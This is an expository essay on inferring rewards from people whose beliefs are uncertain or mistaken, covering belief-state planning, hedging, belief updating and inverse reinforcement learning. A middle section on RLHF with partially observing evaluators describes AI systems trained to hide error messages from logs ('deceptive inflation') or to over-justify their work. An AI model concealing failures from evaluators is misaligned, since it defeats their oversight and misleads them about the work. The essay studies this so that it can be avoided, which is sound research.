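QMDP assumes that all uncertainty about the state will vanish after one step, as *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) notes that a QMDP planner therefore never chooses actions in order to reduce its uncertainty, though they may happen to do so.

Suppose the two routes part an hour's walk from home and the traveller can only call from home. At p = 0.6, a belief-state planner expects 7.4 from calling first and 6 from setting off without calling. A QMDP traveller learns nothing more on the way but assumes they will know about the bridge by the time they reach the fork. They therefore expect 8.4 from setting off without calling and 7.4 from calling first. They never call, whatever p is.

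Phone calls alone don't distinguish this person from someone who is certain, but their other choices are more revealing. A QMDP traveller still weighs 10p against 6 at the fork and may switch routes if they happen to hear a rumor on the way, while a traveller with p = 1 won't switch.

Arora and colleagues describe a drone that has to find a car in a grid of nine squares. Moving to a neighboring square carries a penalty of 1, and climbing high enough to see the whole grid carries a penalty of 2. A drone that knew where the car was would never climb, so a planner that relies on fully informed plans never climbs either. Arora and colleagues claim that such a planner would also never listen in a version of the tiger problem where the right door gives a reward of 100, the wrong one gives nothing, and listening is perfectly reliable but carries a penalty of 1. But the QMDP formula gives 50 for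 opening either door and 99 for listening, so the planner does listen. It listens only because that lets a turn pass for a small penalty. If it could wait for a penalty of 0.5, it would keep waiting and learn nothing.

Planners can also undervalue information because they run out of time. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) looks at a planner that estimates the value of actions by simulating what might follow. Gathering information delays the reward, and the benefit shows up only if the planner also simulates the right actions afterward. With limited time, the planner tends to simulate other actions instead. A hurried person may similarly overlook the value of checking, so an observer who takes every missing check as a sign of certainty may mistake hurried people for confident ones.

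### Taking the middle route

A second version of the example replaces the phone with a lane that runs past the bridge. The traveller can cross the bridge if it's open and continue to a ford if it isn't. The lane is worth 8 if the bridge is open and 5 if it's closed, so its expected reward is 5 + 3p. It beats the road when p is above 1/3 and beats the bridge when p is below 5/7. Between those values, the lane is the best choice for an unsure traveller, although it would never be best for someone who knew whether the bridge was open.

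Taking the lane can be stronger evidence of uncertainty than a phone call. At β = 1, a traveller with p = 0.6 takes the lane 53% of the time, compared with 12% for one with p = 1, a ratio of 4.5. At β = 3 the ratio is over 300, because a traveller who is sure the bridge is open gives up 2 by taking the lane. The evidence against p = 0 is weaker, with ratios of 2 at β = 1 and 18 at β = 3, because a traveller who is sure the bridge is closed gives up only 1.

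Unsure travellers don't hedge if p is below 1/3 or above 5/7. Belief-state planners also don't hedge if they can find out the answer with little loss of reward. If the phone works and calling takes 1 off the reward, the expected reward from calling is 5 + 4p, which beats the lane for any p above zero. If calling takes off 2, the lane is better for any p below 1. So the observer should expect hedging mainly where information is unavailable or getting it takes a lot off the reward. When a traveller could call for a small penalty, the absence of hedging is only weak evidence that the traveller is confident.

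Hedging, like the call, can't reveal a confident belief in an intermediate chance. A traveller who is sure the keeper's coin has a 0.6 chance of "open" expects 6.8 from the lane and 6 from each of the other routes, and so takes the lane too. This follows from the averaging argument for single decisions, and adding more routes doesn't help.

Risk aversion also leads people to the middle option. Suppose a traveller cares about the square root of the reward, so that going from 0 to 5 matters more than going from 5 to 10. The lane is then best for p between 0.36 and 0.87. At p = 0.8, this traveller takes the lane, while a risk-neutral one would take the bridge. An observer who sees the traveller take the lane and assumes risk neutrality will wrongly infer that p is below 0.71. To correct this, the observer needs to see the traveller choose between gambles with known odds.

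Many people are ambiguity averse, which means that they dislike betting when they don't know the odds. In a standard model by Gilboa and Schmeidler, such a person considers a set of possible probabilities and judges each option by the worst of them. Suppose the traveller thinks p could be anything from 0.5 to 1. Then the bridge scores 5, the road 6 and the lane 6.5, so they take the lane. If they instead knew that the bridge was open on exactly 75% of days, the bridge would score 7.5 and the lane 7.25, so they would take the bridge. In a single decision, being unsure is equivalent to being sure of the average if the demonstrator maximises expected reward, but not if they are ambiguity averse. Ambiguity aversion therefore makes an unsure demonstrator easier to recognise.

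### Slow to change their mind

Suppose the traveller sees a clue that is four times as likely if the bridge is closed as if it's open, such as an empty road on the far side of the river. With p = 0.6, the odds on "open" drop from 1.5 to 0.375 and p falls to 0.27. A starting p of 0.99 falls only to 0.96. The table shows how many independent clues of this strength would make each traveller prefer the road, and how surprised they would be to find the bridge closed without having seen any clues.

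| Starting p | After one clue | Clues needed to prefer the road | Surprise at a closed bridge, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 4 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 1 | No number is enough | Infinite |

A traveller who ignores three good clues and changes course at the fourth was nearly certain, but had p below 1. One who ignores all four may have been at p = 1, or at p = 0.999, which takes five clues to overturn, so no finite number of clues can prove complete certainty.

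Slow updating has other causes. The traveller may think the clue is weak, perhaps because that road is often empty. They may also be bad at weighing evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. In *How much do we learn?*, Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) use choices to measure two related biases, conservatism (updating too little in general) and a tendency to read evidence as confirming what one already thinks.

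Measuring beliefs both before and after the clue helps. The odds fall by a factor of four for any traveller who applies Bayes' rule and agrees about the strength of the clue, whether their belief goes from 0.99 to 0.96 or from 0.6 to 0.27. If a traveller goes from 0.6 to 0.55, their odds have fallen by a factor of only 1.2. That traveller was never sure about the bridge, so the small change must come from how they treated the evidence.

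Ignoring evidence may even be sensible. In *Frugal inference for control*, Olivos-Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow (2025) model agents that are penalized for each bit of information their beliefs carry about the hidden state, for effort, and for missing the target. The setting is linear and Gaussian, and the agents know the true dynamics. When the penalty for information is low or the penalty for errors is high, an agent does the full Bayesian calculation. Otherwise it leaves some of its uncertainty unresolved and makes up for the worse estimates by moving more.

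An agent can do the full Bayesian calculation in only one way, but it can approximate it in several equally good ways. Credulous agents put too much trust in each new observation and keep reversing direction to correct themselves, while skeptical agents favor their own predictions and correct errors gradually. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, both kinds kept the pole upright and performed equally well on average. To an observer, however, each strategy looks just like perfect Bayesian updating in a mistaken model of the world. Someone who inferred the skeptical agent's beliefs from its movements would conclude that it was confidently wrong about the dynamics, even though it knew them.

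The observer could tell the two apart by raising the penalty for errors. Once the penalty was high enough, the frugal agent would start doing the full calculation, while a confidently mistaken agent would keep making the same estimation errors.

### Finding the bridge closed

When they find the bridge closed, the traveller who started at p = 0.6 and the one who started at p = 0.99 both move to p = 0 for that day. Under Bayes' rule, their new beliefs about that day are the same however surprised they were. If the second traveller's 6.6-bit surprise affects behavior more than the first's 1.3-bit surprise, it must do so by changing what the traveller believes about other days.

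Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, offers a model that covers the traveller at p = 1, for whom Bayes' rule has no answer, and also allows strong reactions to news that was merely unlikely. The agent has several theories of the world in mind, a weight for each, and a threshold ε. They start by picking the theory with the most weight and acting as if it were the only one. When news arrives, there are two possibilities:

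- If the chosen theory gave the news a probability above ε, the agent keeps that theory and applies Bayes' rule as usual.
- If it gave the news a probability of ε or less, the agent rejects it. They multiply the original weight of every theory by the probability that the theory gave to the news, pick the new winner, and apply Bayes' rule to that.

When ε = 0, the agent follows Bayes' rule wherever it applies and changes theory only after something "impossible" happens.

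Suppose the traveller has three theories, each of which treats the days as independent. The bridge is open 99% of the time under the first, 50% under the second and 10% under the third. The theories' weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and ε is 0.05. The traveller adopts the first theory, sets p = 0.99, and then finds the bridge closed, which had a probability of only 0.01 under that theory. The weights become 0.6 × 0.01, 0.3 × 0.5 and 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.006, 0.15 and 0.09. The second theory now has the largest weight, so tomorrow p = 0.5.

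A belief-state planner with the same theories and weights would average over them instead. They would start at p = 0.75 and fall to 0.37 after the closure. Someone certain of the first theory would stay at 0.99 throughout. With a phone call costing 1, we get three different patterns:

| Traveller | Before the closure | The day after |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over all three theories | Calls | Calls |
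| Uses one theory until it fails | Takes the bridge without calling | Calls |
| Certain of the 99% theory | Takes the bridge without calling | Takes the bridge without calling |

In the earlier working-paper version, Ortoleva (2010) remarks that nobody can tell the first two travellers apart by looking at a single belief, because we see only the belief and not where it came from. We have to see a belief change to separate them. Even a sudden change doesn't prove that a traveller rejected a theory, because the averaging traveller's belief also fell by half after one bad day.

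A cleaner test is to ask both travellers, before the closure, which route they would choose tomorrow, without a phone, if they found the bridge closed today. The averaging traveller says the road, and later chooses it. The traveller who uses one theory at a time says the bridge, because their theory treats one closure as bad luck, but then chooses the road after the closure happens. Economists call this reversal a failure of dynamic consistency, and Ortoleva shows that it occurs in the model only when ε is above zero.

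The observer still can't recover everything. If a closure with probability 0.01 makes someone change theory and one with probability 0.2 doesn't, any ε from 0.01 to just below 0.2 fits. The person may also have theories in reserve that they haven't yet used. Useful observations may be very few, because these changes happen only after unlikely events. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2010) shows that someone who rarely changes models this way is approximately dynamically consistent, so they look like an ordinary Bayesian over most of the record. Still, relying on one theory at a time does seem to be common. In the experiments in *Weighting Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2025), people's most common rule was to put all their weight on the model that best fitted the data.

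### How far beliefs should move

So far the observer has needed to know what evidence the traveller saw. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) found a way to test beliefs without knowing this. They reason that a Bayesian who keeps changing their mind should, on average, become more certain by a matching amount.

Let p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on be someone's successive beliefs about a yes-or-no question. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, and uncertainty at any time is p(1 − p). For one step from p to p′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty comes to

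(2p − 1)(p − p′)

A Bayesian with correct beliefs about the evidence can't expect their belief to rise or fall, so p − p′ averages zero whatever p is. Expected movement therefore equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

Suppose the bridge is open 60% of the time and the traveller starts at p = 0.6, with uncertainty 0.24. When they arrive, their belief moves to 1 with probability 0.6, a movement of 0.16, or to 0 with probability 0.4, a movement of 0.36. The average movement is 0.24, which equals the initial uncertainty, as it should.

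Suppose the bridge is open only half the time, but the traveller starts every day at 0.99. Their average movement is 0.49 and their average reduction in uncertainty is 0.0099, so the ratio is about 50. A few days with the bridge closed are enough to show that this traveller is confidently mistaken. A mistaken belief closer to 0.5 lowers the ratio instead. If the bridge is open 80% of the time and the traveller starts at 0.6, the movement is 0.20 and the reduction is 0.24, a ratio of 0.83.

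But if someone with p = 1 never goes near the bridge, their beliefs don't move and their uncertainty doesn't fall, so they pass the test. The test also can't detect a person who ignores some of the evidence, as Augenblick and Rabin (2019) acknowledge in their working-paper version. And because 2p − 1 is zero at p = 0.5, the test gives no information about a single step from there.

Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, gives an example that happens to fall into this last gap. A person's belief starts at 0.5, then rises to 0.8 a quarter of the time and to 1 the rest of the time. A belief that always rises looks like a plain violation of Bayes' rule, yet average movement and average uncertainty reduction are both 0.21.

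Molavi shows that this person can be a Bayesian with a false belief about the evidence. They think there is a 44% chance of a third signal that would prove them wrong. That signal never comes, and they keep treating its absence as evidence that they are right. A traveller who is unsure about the bridge might do this if they were confidently mistaken about the radio, believing that it usually announces closures when it never does.

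More generally, if we don't know what evidence people see or what they think it means, almost any change of belief is consistent with Bayes' rule. The main exception is a belief that rises from zero, and even that is allowed after a signal the person had thought impossible. Someone whose beliefs fail a movement test may therefore be either violating Bayes' rule or applying it correctly with false beliefs about the evidence.

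Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and those whose beliefs moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. Random error in the reports probably isn't the cause, because it would have to be huge. Several other explanations fit. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, giving slightly too little weight to earlier evidence produced an excess of 14%, and overreacting to new evidence by a quarter produced 27%. Mild overconfidence could also explain the result. A traveller who starts each day 65% sure that the bridge is open, when it is open half the time, also shows an excess of 20%.

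## Theory: how each assumption changes the inferred reward

Suppose an observer sees the traveller take the road on a morning when the bridge was open. Let V be the value to the traveller of crossing an open bridge and r the value of taking the road, with a closed bridge worth 0 as before. The true values are V = 10 and r = 6, but the observer now has to infer both.

If the phone is dead, a traveller who thinks the bridge is open with probability p expects pV from it, so taking the road means r is above pV. If they know the bridge is open, r is above V and they prefer the road. If p is 0.5, V is below 2r, so they may like the bridge almost twice as much as the road. If they are sure the bridge is closed, V could be anything.

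The table adds a working phone, which reduces the reward by 1. Each cell shows what the observer can conclude from the behavior under one assumption about the traveller's belief.

| What the traveller does | Sure the bridge is open | Unsure, p = 0.5 | Sure the bridge is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the road, with no phone | V < r | V < 2r | Nothing about V |
| Takes the road without calling | V < r | V < 2r and V < r + 2 | Nothing about V |
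| Calls, hears "open" and crosses | V > r, but the call makes no sense | V > r + 2 and r > 2 | V > r, but the call makes no sense |
| Goes to the bridge without calling | V > r | V > 2r and r < 2 | Makes no sense unless r is negative |

A working phone narrows the range of possible V even if the traveller doesn't use it. With r = 6, an unsure traveller who takes the road must have V below 12 if the phone doesn't work, but below 8 if it does, because with V above 8 they would have done better to call.

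### What a call says about rewards

At p = 0.5, calling first has an expected reward of 0.5V + 0.5r − 1. This beats the road if V is above r + 2, and beats going straight to the bridge if r is above 2. For other values of p, the conditions are

V − r > 1/p and r > 1/(1 − p)

From the crossing alone, we can infer only that V is above r. This holds whatever the traveller believed at first, because they knew the bridge was open when they crossed. We can also infer something about the size of the difference from the call, since the traveller gave up 1 for the chance to act on it, but we need to know p to work out how large the difference is.

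An observer who assumes that the traveller was certain all along can't explain the call this way. The observer could treat it as noise, but noise explains a habit poorly. If the traveller is sure the bridge is open, going straight there always beats calling by 1, so softmax gives a call a chance of at most one half. If the traveller calls every morning and the observer knows V and r, the best-fitting β is about 0.27, which gives a call a chance of only 36%. At that β, the traveller would choose an open bridge over the road only three times in four, so the observer would also conclude that the traveller's other choices are unreliable.

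The observer could instead give phone calls their own reward. Any value above 1 makes calling worthwhile, and the fit to the traveller's behaviour can then be as close as we like. The observer would discover the mistake only on a day when the traveller already knew about the bridge and didn't call.

### Doubts read as tastes, and mistakes read as gambles

The observer wrongly infers that the traveller loves phone calls because they treat an unsure traveller as certain. They make the same error when the traveller hedges. At p = 0.6, the traveller takes the lane that runs past the bridge, although on an open day the lane is worth 8 and the bridge 10. An observer who thinks the traveller knew the bridge was open has to add at least 2 to the lane's value to explain the choice, perhaps by inferring that the traveller likes the view.

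The opposite error is to treat a confidently mistaken traveller as unsure, which makes their mistake look like a considered gamble. Suppose the traveller is sure that the bridge is open, walks straight to it and finds it closed. We can infer only that V is above r. But an observer who assumes p = 0.5 thinks the traveller knowingly took an even chance of getting nothing, and turned down the chance to find out by phone for 1. That choice makes sense only if V is above 2r and r is below 2. The observer could keep r at its true value of 6 only by concluding that V is above 12 and that the traveller would give up more than 3 to avoid a phone call.

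We can work out the size of these errors for the version without a phone. Suppose the observer knows r and β, watches many mornings, and assumes a probability p̂ where the traveller's is really p. The log-odds of choosing the bridge over the road are β(pV − r), so the observer's estimate of V is

V̂ = (p/p̂) V

Suppose an assistant uses this estimate to choose routes for the traveller and can see whether the bridge is open. The traveller's old beliefs should no longer matter, but any part of them that the observer mistook for reward will still affect the choice.

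| Traveller's belief | Observer's assumption | Inferred V (truth: 10) | Assistant's choice when the bridge is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | p = 1 | 5 | Road, losing 4 |
| p = 1 | p = 0.5 | 20 | Bridge |
| p = 0 | p = 0.5 | 0 | Road, losing 4 |
| p = 0 | p = 1 | 0 | Road, losing 4 |
| p = 0 | p = 0 | Could be anything | Has to ask |

The assistant chooses wrongly on open days whenever V̂ is below 6, which happens when p is less than 0.6 times p̂. Treating doubt as a preference always makes V̂ too low, and in the first row it's low enough to reverse the ranking. The same error can also make the assistant phone every morning for news it already has, losing 1 each time, or take the lane on open days, losing 2.

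If a mistake sent a traveller to the bridge, reading it as a gamble does them no harm once they are well informed, because a V̂ of 20 still ranks the bridge above the road. But if the mistake kept them away from the bridge, an assistant that reads it as a gamble will keep them away too, even though it can see that the bridge is open. So when we act for someone who is better informed than they were when we watched them, the dangerous errors are those that undervalue what they avoided.

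An inflated V̂ becomes dangerous when the assistant also doesn't know whether the bridge is open. If the bridge has a 0.4 chance of being open, a V̂ of 20 gives it an expected reward of 8, so the assistant takes the bridge instead of the road, even though the bridge's true expected reward is 4.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

People who compare AI outputs are demonstrators too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, evaluators say which of two outputs they prefer. A program infers a reward from their answers, and developers train the AI system to maximize that reward. The usual choice model is softmax with two options, where each option's value is its return, the total reward over everything the system did. This assumes that the evaluators know everything the system did.

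Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when they don't. Their evaluator sees an observation o, such as a log file, and has a belief B(s | o) about the sequence of states s that produced it. The evaluator compares outputs by their expected return under that belief:

G_obs = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

When the same events always produce the same log, a program that assumes evaluators saw everything learns G_obs, up to an added constant, instead of the true return G(s). Training then makes the system's work look as good as possible. The program has made the same error as an observer who sees a traveller act on pV and mistakes pV for V.

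These evaluators are unsure, and their probabilities may also be wrong; a confidently mistaken evaluator is a special case. Doubt alone isn't the problem, since Lang and colleagues show that if evaluators knew exactly how the system chooses its actions and reasoned perfectly about it, G_obs and G would give every system the same average score. In practice, nobody knows this, and training keeps changing how the system behaves, so a belief that was once accurate may no longer be.

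In one of their examples, a system installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, the software for running calculations on the card. It can also add a command that hides error messages. With a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure, the returns are:

| What the system does after installing the drivers | What the log shows about CUDA | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Nothing | 1 |
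| Tries openly and fails | An error | −4 |
| Tries, fails and hides the error | Nothing | −5 |
| Tries and succeeds | Success | 11 |

Let h be the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure when the log shows nothing about CUDA. They value such a log at 1 − 6h and an open failure at −4, so they prefer the log whenever h is below 5/6. Even an evaluator who is 80% sure that the log means a hidden failure prefers it (−3.8) to an error message (−4).

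If the installation succeeds half the time and h is 0.5, hiding errors has an average true return of 3, but evaluators estimate it at 4.5. Trying openly has an average true return of 3.5, which evaluators estimate correctly. Training therefore favors the system that hides its errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. On average, evaluators overestimate this system's return by more than they overestimate a truly optimal system's, and it also looks better to them.

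Suspicious evaluators cause a different problem. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the system should install the drivers and stop, for a return of 1. If h is 0.9, the evaluator suspects a cover-up and estimates the return from stopping at −4.4. The estimate for trying openly is −2.5, which is also its true average return. Training therefore favors an open attempt that will probably fail, because it gives the evaluator less reason to suspect a cover-up. This is *overjustification*, in which evaluators underestimate the system by less but its true return is lower. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

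They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, a system that is optimal by G_obs but not by G must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with one that is optimal by G but not by G_obs. The theorem is about systems trained to perfection on unlimited comparisons, so we can't infer from it how often either failure happens in practice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites experiments in which language models misled people who had too little time or expertise to check their answers, so at least the overestimation isn't confined to theory.

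### What stays unknown when we know the beliefs

Suppose the program has an exact model of what evaluators believe after seeing each log. It can then search for a return function G that would produce the evaluators' choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that the beliefs and choices determine G up to an added constant and a set of changes they call the *ambiguity*. A change belongs to this set if some reward for individual states could produce it and it averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible log.

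The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the system was ready to hide an error. If evaluators think the two cases are equally likely, their choices reveal only the average reward of the two. The program could add 100 to the reward for success with hiding and subtract 100 from the reward for success without it, without changing any comparison. A system trained on that reward would learn to hide errors, even though the program had the evaluators' beliefs right.

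In another example, the program can infer the reward without ambiguity. The system installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installation reports only errors, so a log that doesn't mention NumPy may mean that the system succeeded quietly or that it never tried. But the reward for not trying is a sum of rewards for states that also appear in other logs, where the evaluators know what happened. The program can work out that sum from the other logs and subtract it, which leaves the reward for quiet success.

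Before this correction, the NumPy example also shows that the failures depend on how much evaluators trust an empty log. Suppose success adds 5, failure subtracts 1, each happens half the time, and a long report of success subtracts 1. Evaluators who think an empty log has a 0.9 chance of meaning a quiet success value it at 4.5, so the system learns not to try. If they put that chance at 0.1, the system learns to produce the long report, which they'd rather not read. In both cases, installing NumPy without the long report has the best true return, 2 on average.

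Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated evaluators, using two settings for each. Standard RLHF found the best behavior in none of the four settings, while a version given the evaluators' beliefs found it in three. Some ambiguity remained in both CUDA settings. The second version failed in one of them, and Lang and colleagues attributed its success in the other to luck.

Knowing the evaluators' beliefs can even lead to a worse choice if the program picks the wrong reward function among those that fit the comparisons. Suppose options A and B are both worth 1 and look identical, while option C is worth 2 and looks different. Evaluators who think A and B are equally likely will value either at 1, so standard RLHF correctly picks C. A program that models their beliefs could instead infer that A is worth 5 and B is worth −3. These values average 1, so they fit every comparison,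 but they would lead the program to pick A.

We will never know the demonstrator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only proportionally small errors in the inferred return. The size of those errors depends heavily on the case. With the bridge, assuming 0.55 when p is really 0.5 gives a V̂ of 9.1. Assuming 0.10 when p is really 0.05 is an error of the same size, but it halves V̂ to 5. The bridge has its own version of an ambiguity at p = 0, where even with a perfect model of the traveller's belief, we learn only that their choices contain no information about V.

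### Evaluators who miss something

Lang and Forré model an evaluator's beliefs about *features*, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security hole, because nobody forms a probability distribution over everything that a complex system might have done. Each output has a true strength for each feature, and the evaluator's beliefs about these strengths may be wrong. The true return is the sum of each feature's true strength times its reward. The evaluator's feedback is the same sum, calculated with the strengths they believe in.

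In this model, evaluators can be mistaken even when they see the whole output. Lang and Forré mention an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed the hand had grasped it and gave good feedback. If we know they believed this, we can still correctly infer from their feedback that they like it when the hand grasps the ball.

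Their main example describes code by four features: security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. An evaluator reads four blocks of code. One has a security hole, but the evaluator misses it and sees only valid code. The evaluator believes none of the four blocks has a hole, so their feedback is consistent with any attitude to security holes, including liking them.

Adding a fifth block solves the problem if it's also valid code with a hole and the evaluator notices the hole. Suppose they score the block with the missed hole at 3 and the new one at −7. The evaluator thinks the two blocks differ only in the hole, so a hole must be worth −10. The program can then correct the first score from 3 to −7. A program that assumes the evaluator sees everything would have two blocks with the same features but scores 10 apart. If other feedback had fixed the value of validity at 3, a least-squares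 fit would average the two scores and put the hole at −5. It would treat the evaluator's mistake as noise, just as the observer of the traveller did with the phone call.

Lang and Forré show more generally that a program can infer the correct reward from a mistaken evaluator if the true features of every possible output are a weighted sum of feature sets that the evaluator believed they saw. The evaluator can be wrong about many outputs, as long as they recognise each important feature in some output and the program is given what they believed each time.

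The reward is a sum over features, so the model doesn't distinguish doubt about a feature from a weaker feature. An evaluator who thinks there is a 0.5 chance of a serious hole will give the same feedback as one who is sure of a hole half as serious, because the feedback depends only on the average, as the traveller's single decision does.

Finding out exactly what evaluators believe is hard. Lang and Forré show that a broader model of those beliefs can replace the exact one if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and feedback that the exact one could. They call this *covering* the exact model. If the covering model also leaves no ambiguity, any reward that fits the feedback gives the right returns. But the broader model may leave more ambiguity than the exact one, and removing it may require extra assumptions.

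They illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator sees the grid only from below, so some positions look the same. A model that allows a different reward for every position could reward pressing the button in one position and penalise it in the mirror-image position without changing the evaluator's feedback. If we assume that the evaluator doesn't care which way round the scene is, this ambiguity disappears. For real tasks, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal representations of large AI models, but they don't test this.

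### When the observer has the wrong dynamics

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies errors in the learning program's model, unlike the earlier cases, where the evaluators had false beliefs. Here the evaluators are unsure about the hidden state but right about the dynamics, and they choose between outputs by softmax using the correct belief state at each step. The learning program reconstructs those belief states from the recorded actions and observations. Because its model of the dynamics is only approximate, it gets the belief states slightly wrong, and therefore the reward too.

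The first question is whether errors in the belief states build up over time. Let k measure how much the world forgets: it is 1 if the next state doesn't depend on the current one, and 0 if some pair of states can never lead to the same place under the same action. Let m be the equivalent measure for how much the observations from different states overlap. Zolnouri and Cayci define

α = (1 − k)(4 − 3m)

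and prove that if α is below 1, the expected error in the belief state never exceeds 1/(1 − α) times a bound on the error added at each step. With k = 0.8 and m = 0.5, α is 0.5 and the multiplier is 2. With k = 0.5 and the same m, α is 1.25 and the theorem doesn't apply.

A bridge that opens or closes by a fresh coin toss every day has k = 1, so yesterday's errors don't matter. A bridge that is permanently open or closed has k = 0, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Unfortunately, this is where a belief-state planner has the most to gain from exploring.

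The error in the inferred reward then has an upper bound with three parts:

- A statistical part shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of comparisons N grows.
- A second part comes from the errors in the belief states.
- A third comes from regularisation, a small adjustment that keeps the estimate stable when the comparisons say little about some features.

More comparisons don't directly reduce the last two parts. With the adjustment that Zolnouri and Cayci choose, their sum is roughly proportional to √ε for small ε, where ε is a bound on the average error in the belief states. Halving that sum would therefore require cutting ε to about a quarter of its value. Once N reaches the order of 1/ε, more comparisons improve the bound only slightly.

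The bound is more useful for showing which errors persist than for predicting their size. Its statistical part grows exponentially with the product of the output length, the largest possible feature value and the largest possible reward weight. If that product rises from 1 to 3, the statistical part becomes about 40 times larger.

The evaluators may also be wrong about the dynamics. The last stage of the proof only requires the program's belief states to be close to the ones the evaluators used when they chose. If the evaluators are confidently mistaken, a more accurate model of the world may therefore take the program further from their beliefs. Suppose the bridge stays open in floods, but the traveller thinks it has only a 0.1 chance of being open when the river is high. An observer who knows the bridge stays open will assume p = 1 on those days and infer a V of 1 instead of 10. To infer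 V correctly, the observer has to use the traveller's beliefs about how floods affect the bridge.

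## Simulations: demonstrators whose rewards and beliefs are known

In a simulation, the experimenter writes the demonstrator as a program, so they know exactly what it values and believes. They run an observer program that infers the reward from the demonstrator's behavior, then compare the inferred reward with the true one. Nobody can do this with people, and Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* why asking people what they value doesn't solve the problem. If we misunderstand what affects both their behavior and their answers, we will check one mistake against another without noticing.

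Simulation can't show that people resemble the simulated demonstrators. If we fit a model that includes false beliefs to a person, we will get an estimate of that person's false beliefs even if they have none.

### Scrambled buttons

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out to estimate three things from the same demonstrations: the reward R, the real dynamics T, and the dynamics the demonstrator believes in, which we can call T_A. Each recorded step adds two terms to the log-likelihood:

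log P(a | s; R, T_A) + log T(s′ | s, a)

The action depends on what the demonstrator wants and believes, and the next state depends on how the world really works. The program adjusts its estimates of all three together to maximize the total.

Herman and colleagues tested this on a grid laid over a satellite photograph. A move succeeds with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest, so the demonstrator must weigh shortcuts through the trees against longer but more reliable routes. Their program needed far fewer demonstrations than two earlier methods to predict the demonstrator well, and its estimates also worked better on a second photograph.

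However, in these experiments they assumed that the demonstrator knew the true dynamics, so T_A and T were the same. If such a demonstrator keeps out of the forest, the observer can infer that the forest is hard to cross without ever seeing anyone try. But an observer who reasons this way about a confidently mistaken demonstrator will adopt the demonstrator's mistake.

Reddy and colleagues separated the two in 2018 with a method they call inverse soft Q-learning. The usual way to learn dynamics is to look at what happened after each action, but here the observer wants to know what the demonstrator *expected* to happen, and that isn't in the record. So the method uses several training tasks with known rewards R₁, R₂ and so on. Each task i has its own action values, but all tasks share one set of believed dynamics T:

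Q_i(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R_i(s, a, s′) + γ V_i(s′)]

V_i(s) = log Σ exp Q_i(s, a)

The second line is a smoothed maximum over actions, which suits a demonstrator who chooses by softmax. The program starts with a guess at T and every Q_i. It scores the guess by how probable the recorded actions are under it, minus a penalty for any mismatch between the two sides of the first equation, and adjusts T and the Q_i to raise the score. The observer can then use the resulting T in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on a new task with an unknown reward.

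The method relies on known rewards because the same action can fit different combinations of goals and beliefs. Suppose a corridor has a door at each end and the demonstrator presses the left button. They may want the left door and understand the buttons, or want the right door and believe the buttons are reversed. If we know they want the right door, we can infer that they believe the buttons are reversed. Reddy and colleagues say in a footnote that their method can in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually makes the correct beliefs too difficult to learn.

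One known task isn't enough either. If the target is always the right-hand door, the observer can explain any button press by supposing that the demonstrator thinks that button leads to the door from everywhere. Adding tasks with different targets rules this out, because the same beliefs have to explain the presses in every task. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T so that the demonstrator could expect "left" to move them down, for example, but could not expect a result that no real action would produce.

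The first test used a seven-by-seven grid where any of the 49 squares could be the target. One simulated user had the four direction buttons mixed up in the same way everywhere, and another had them mixed up differently in different parts of the grid. The program's estimates of these beliefs improved with more training tasks, and the uniform mix-up was much easier to learn. Restricting T helped with the uniform mix-up but had mixed effects when the mix-up varied across the grid.

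Another simulated user steered a point toward a target while believing that the arrow keys set its velocity. The keys actually set its acceleration, so the user kept overshooting. The program correctly inferred that this user thought inertia didn't exist.

The test that matters most for preference inference used the uniform mix-up. Reddy and colleagues inferred rewards from the misguided user's actions, trained a new policy on those rewards, and measured how much true reward it collected. An observer that assumed the user understood the buttons failed to learn the reward, but one that used the beliefs learned from the training tasks learned it accurately. A version of Herman and colleagues' program that estimated rewards and false beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first and then the rewards.

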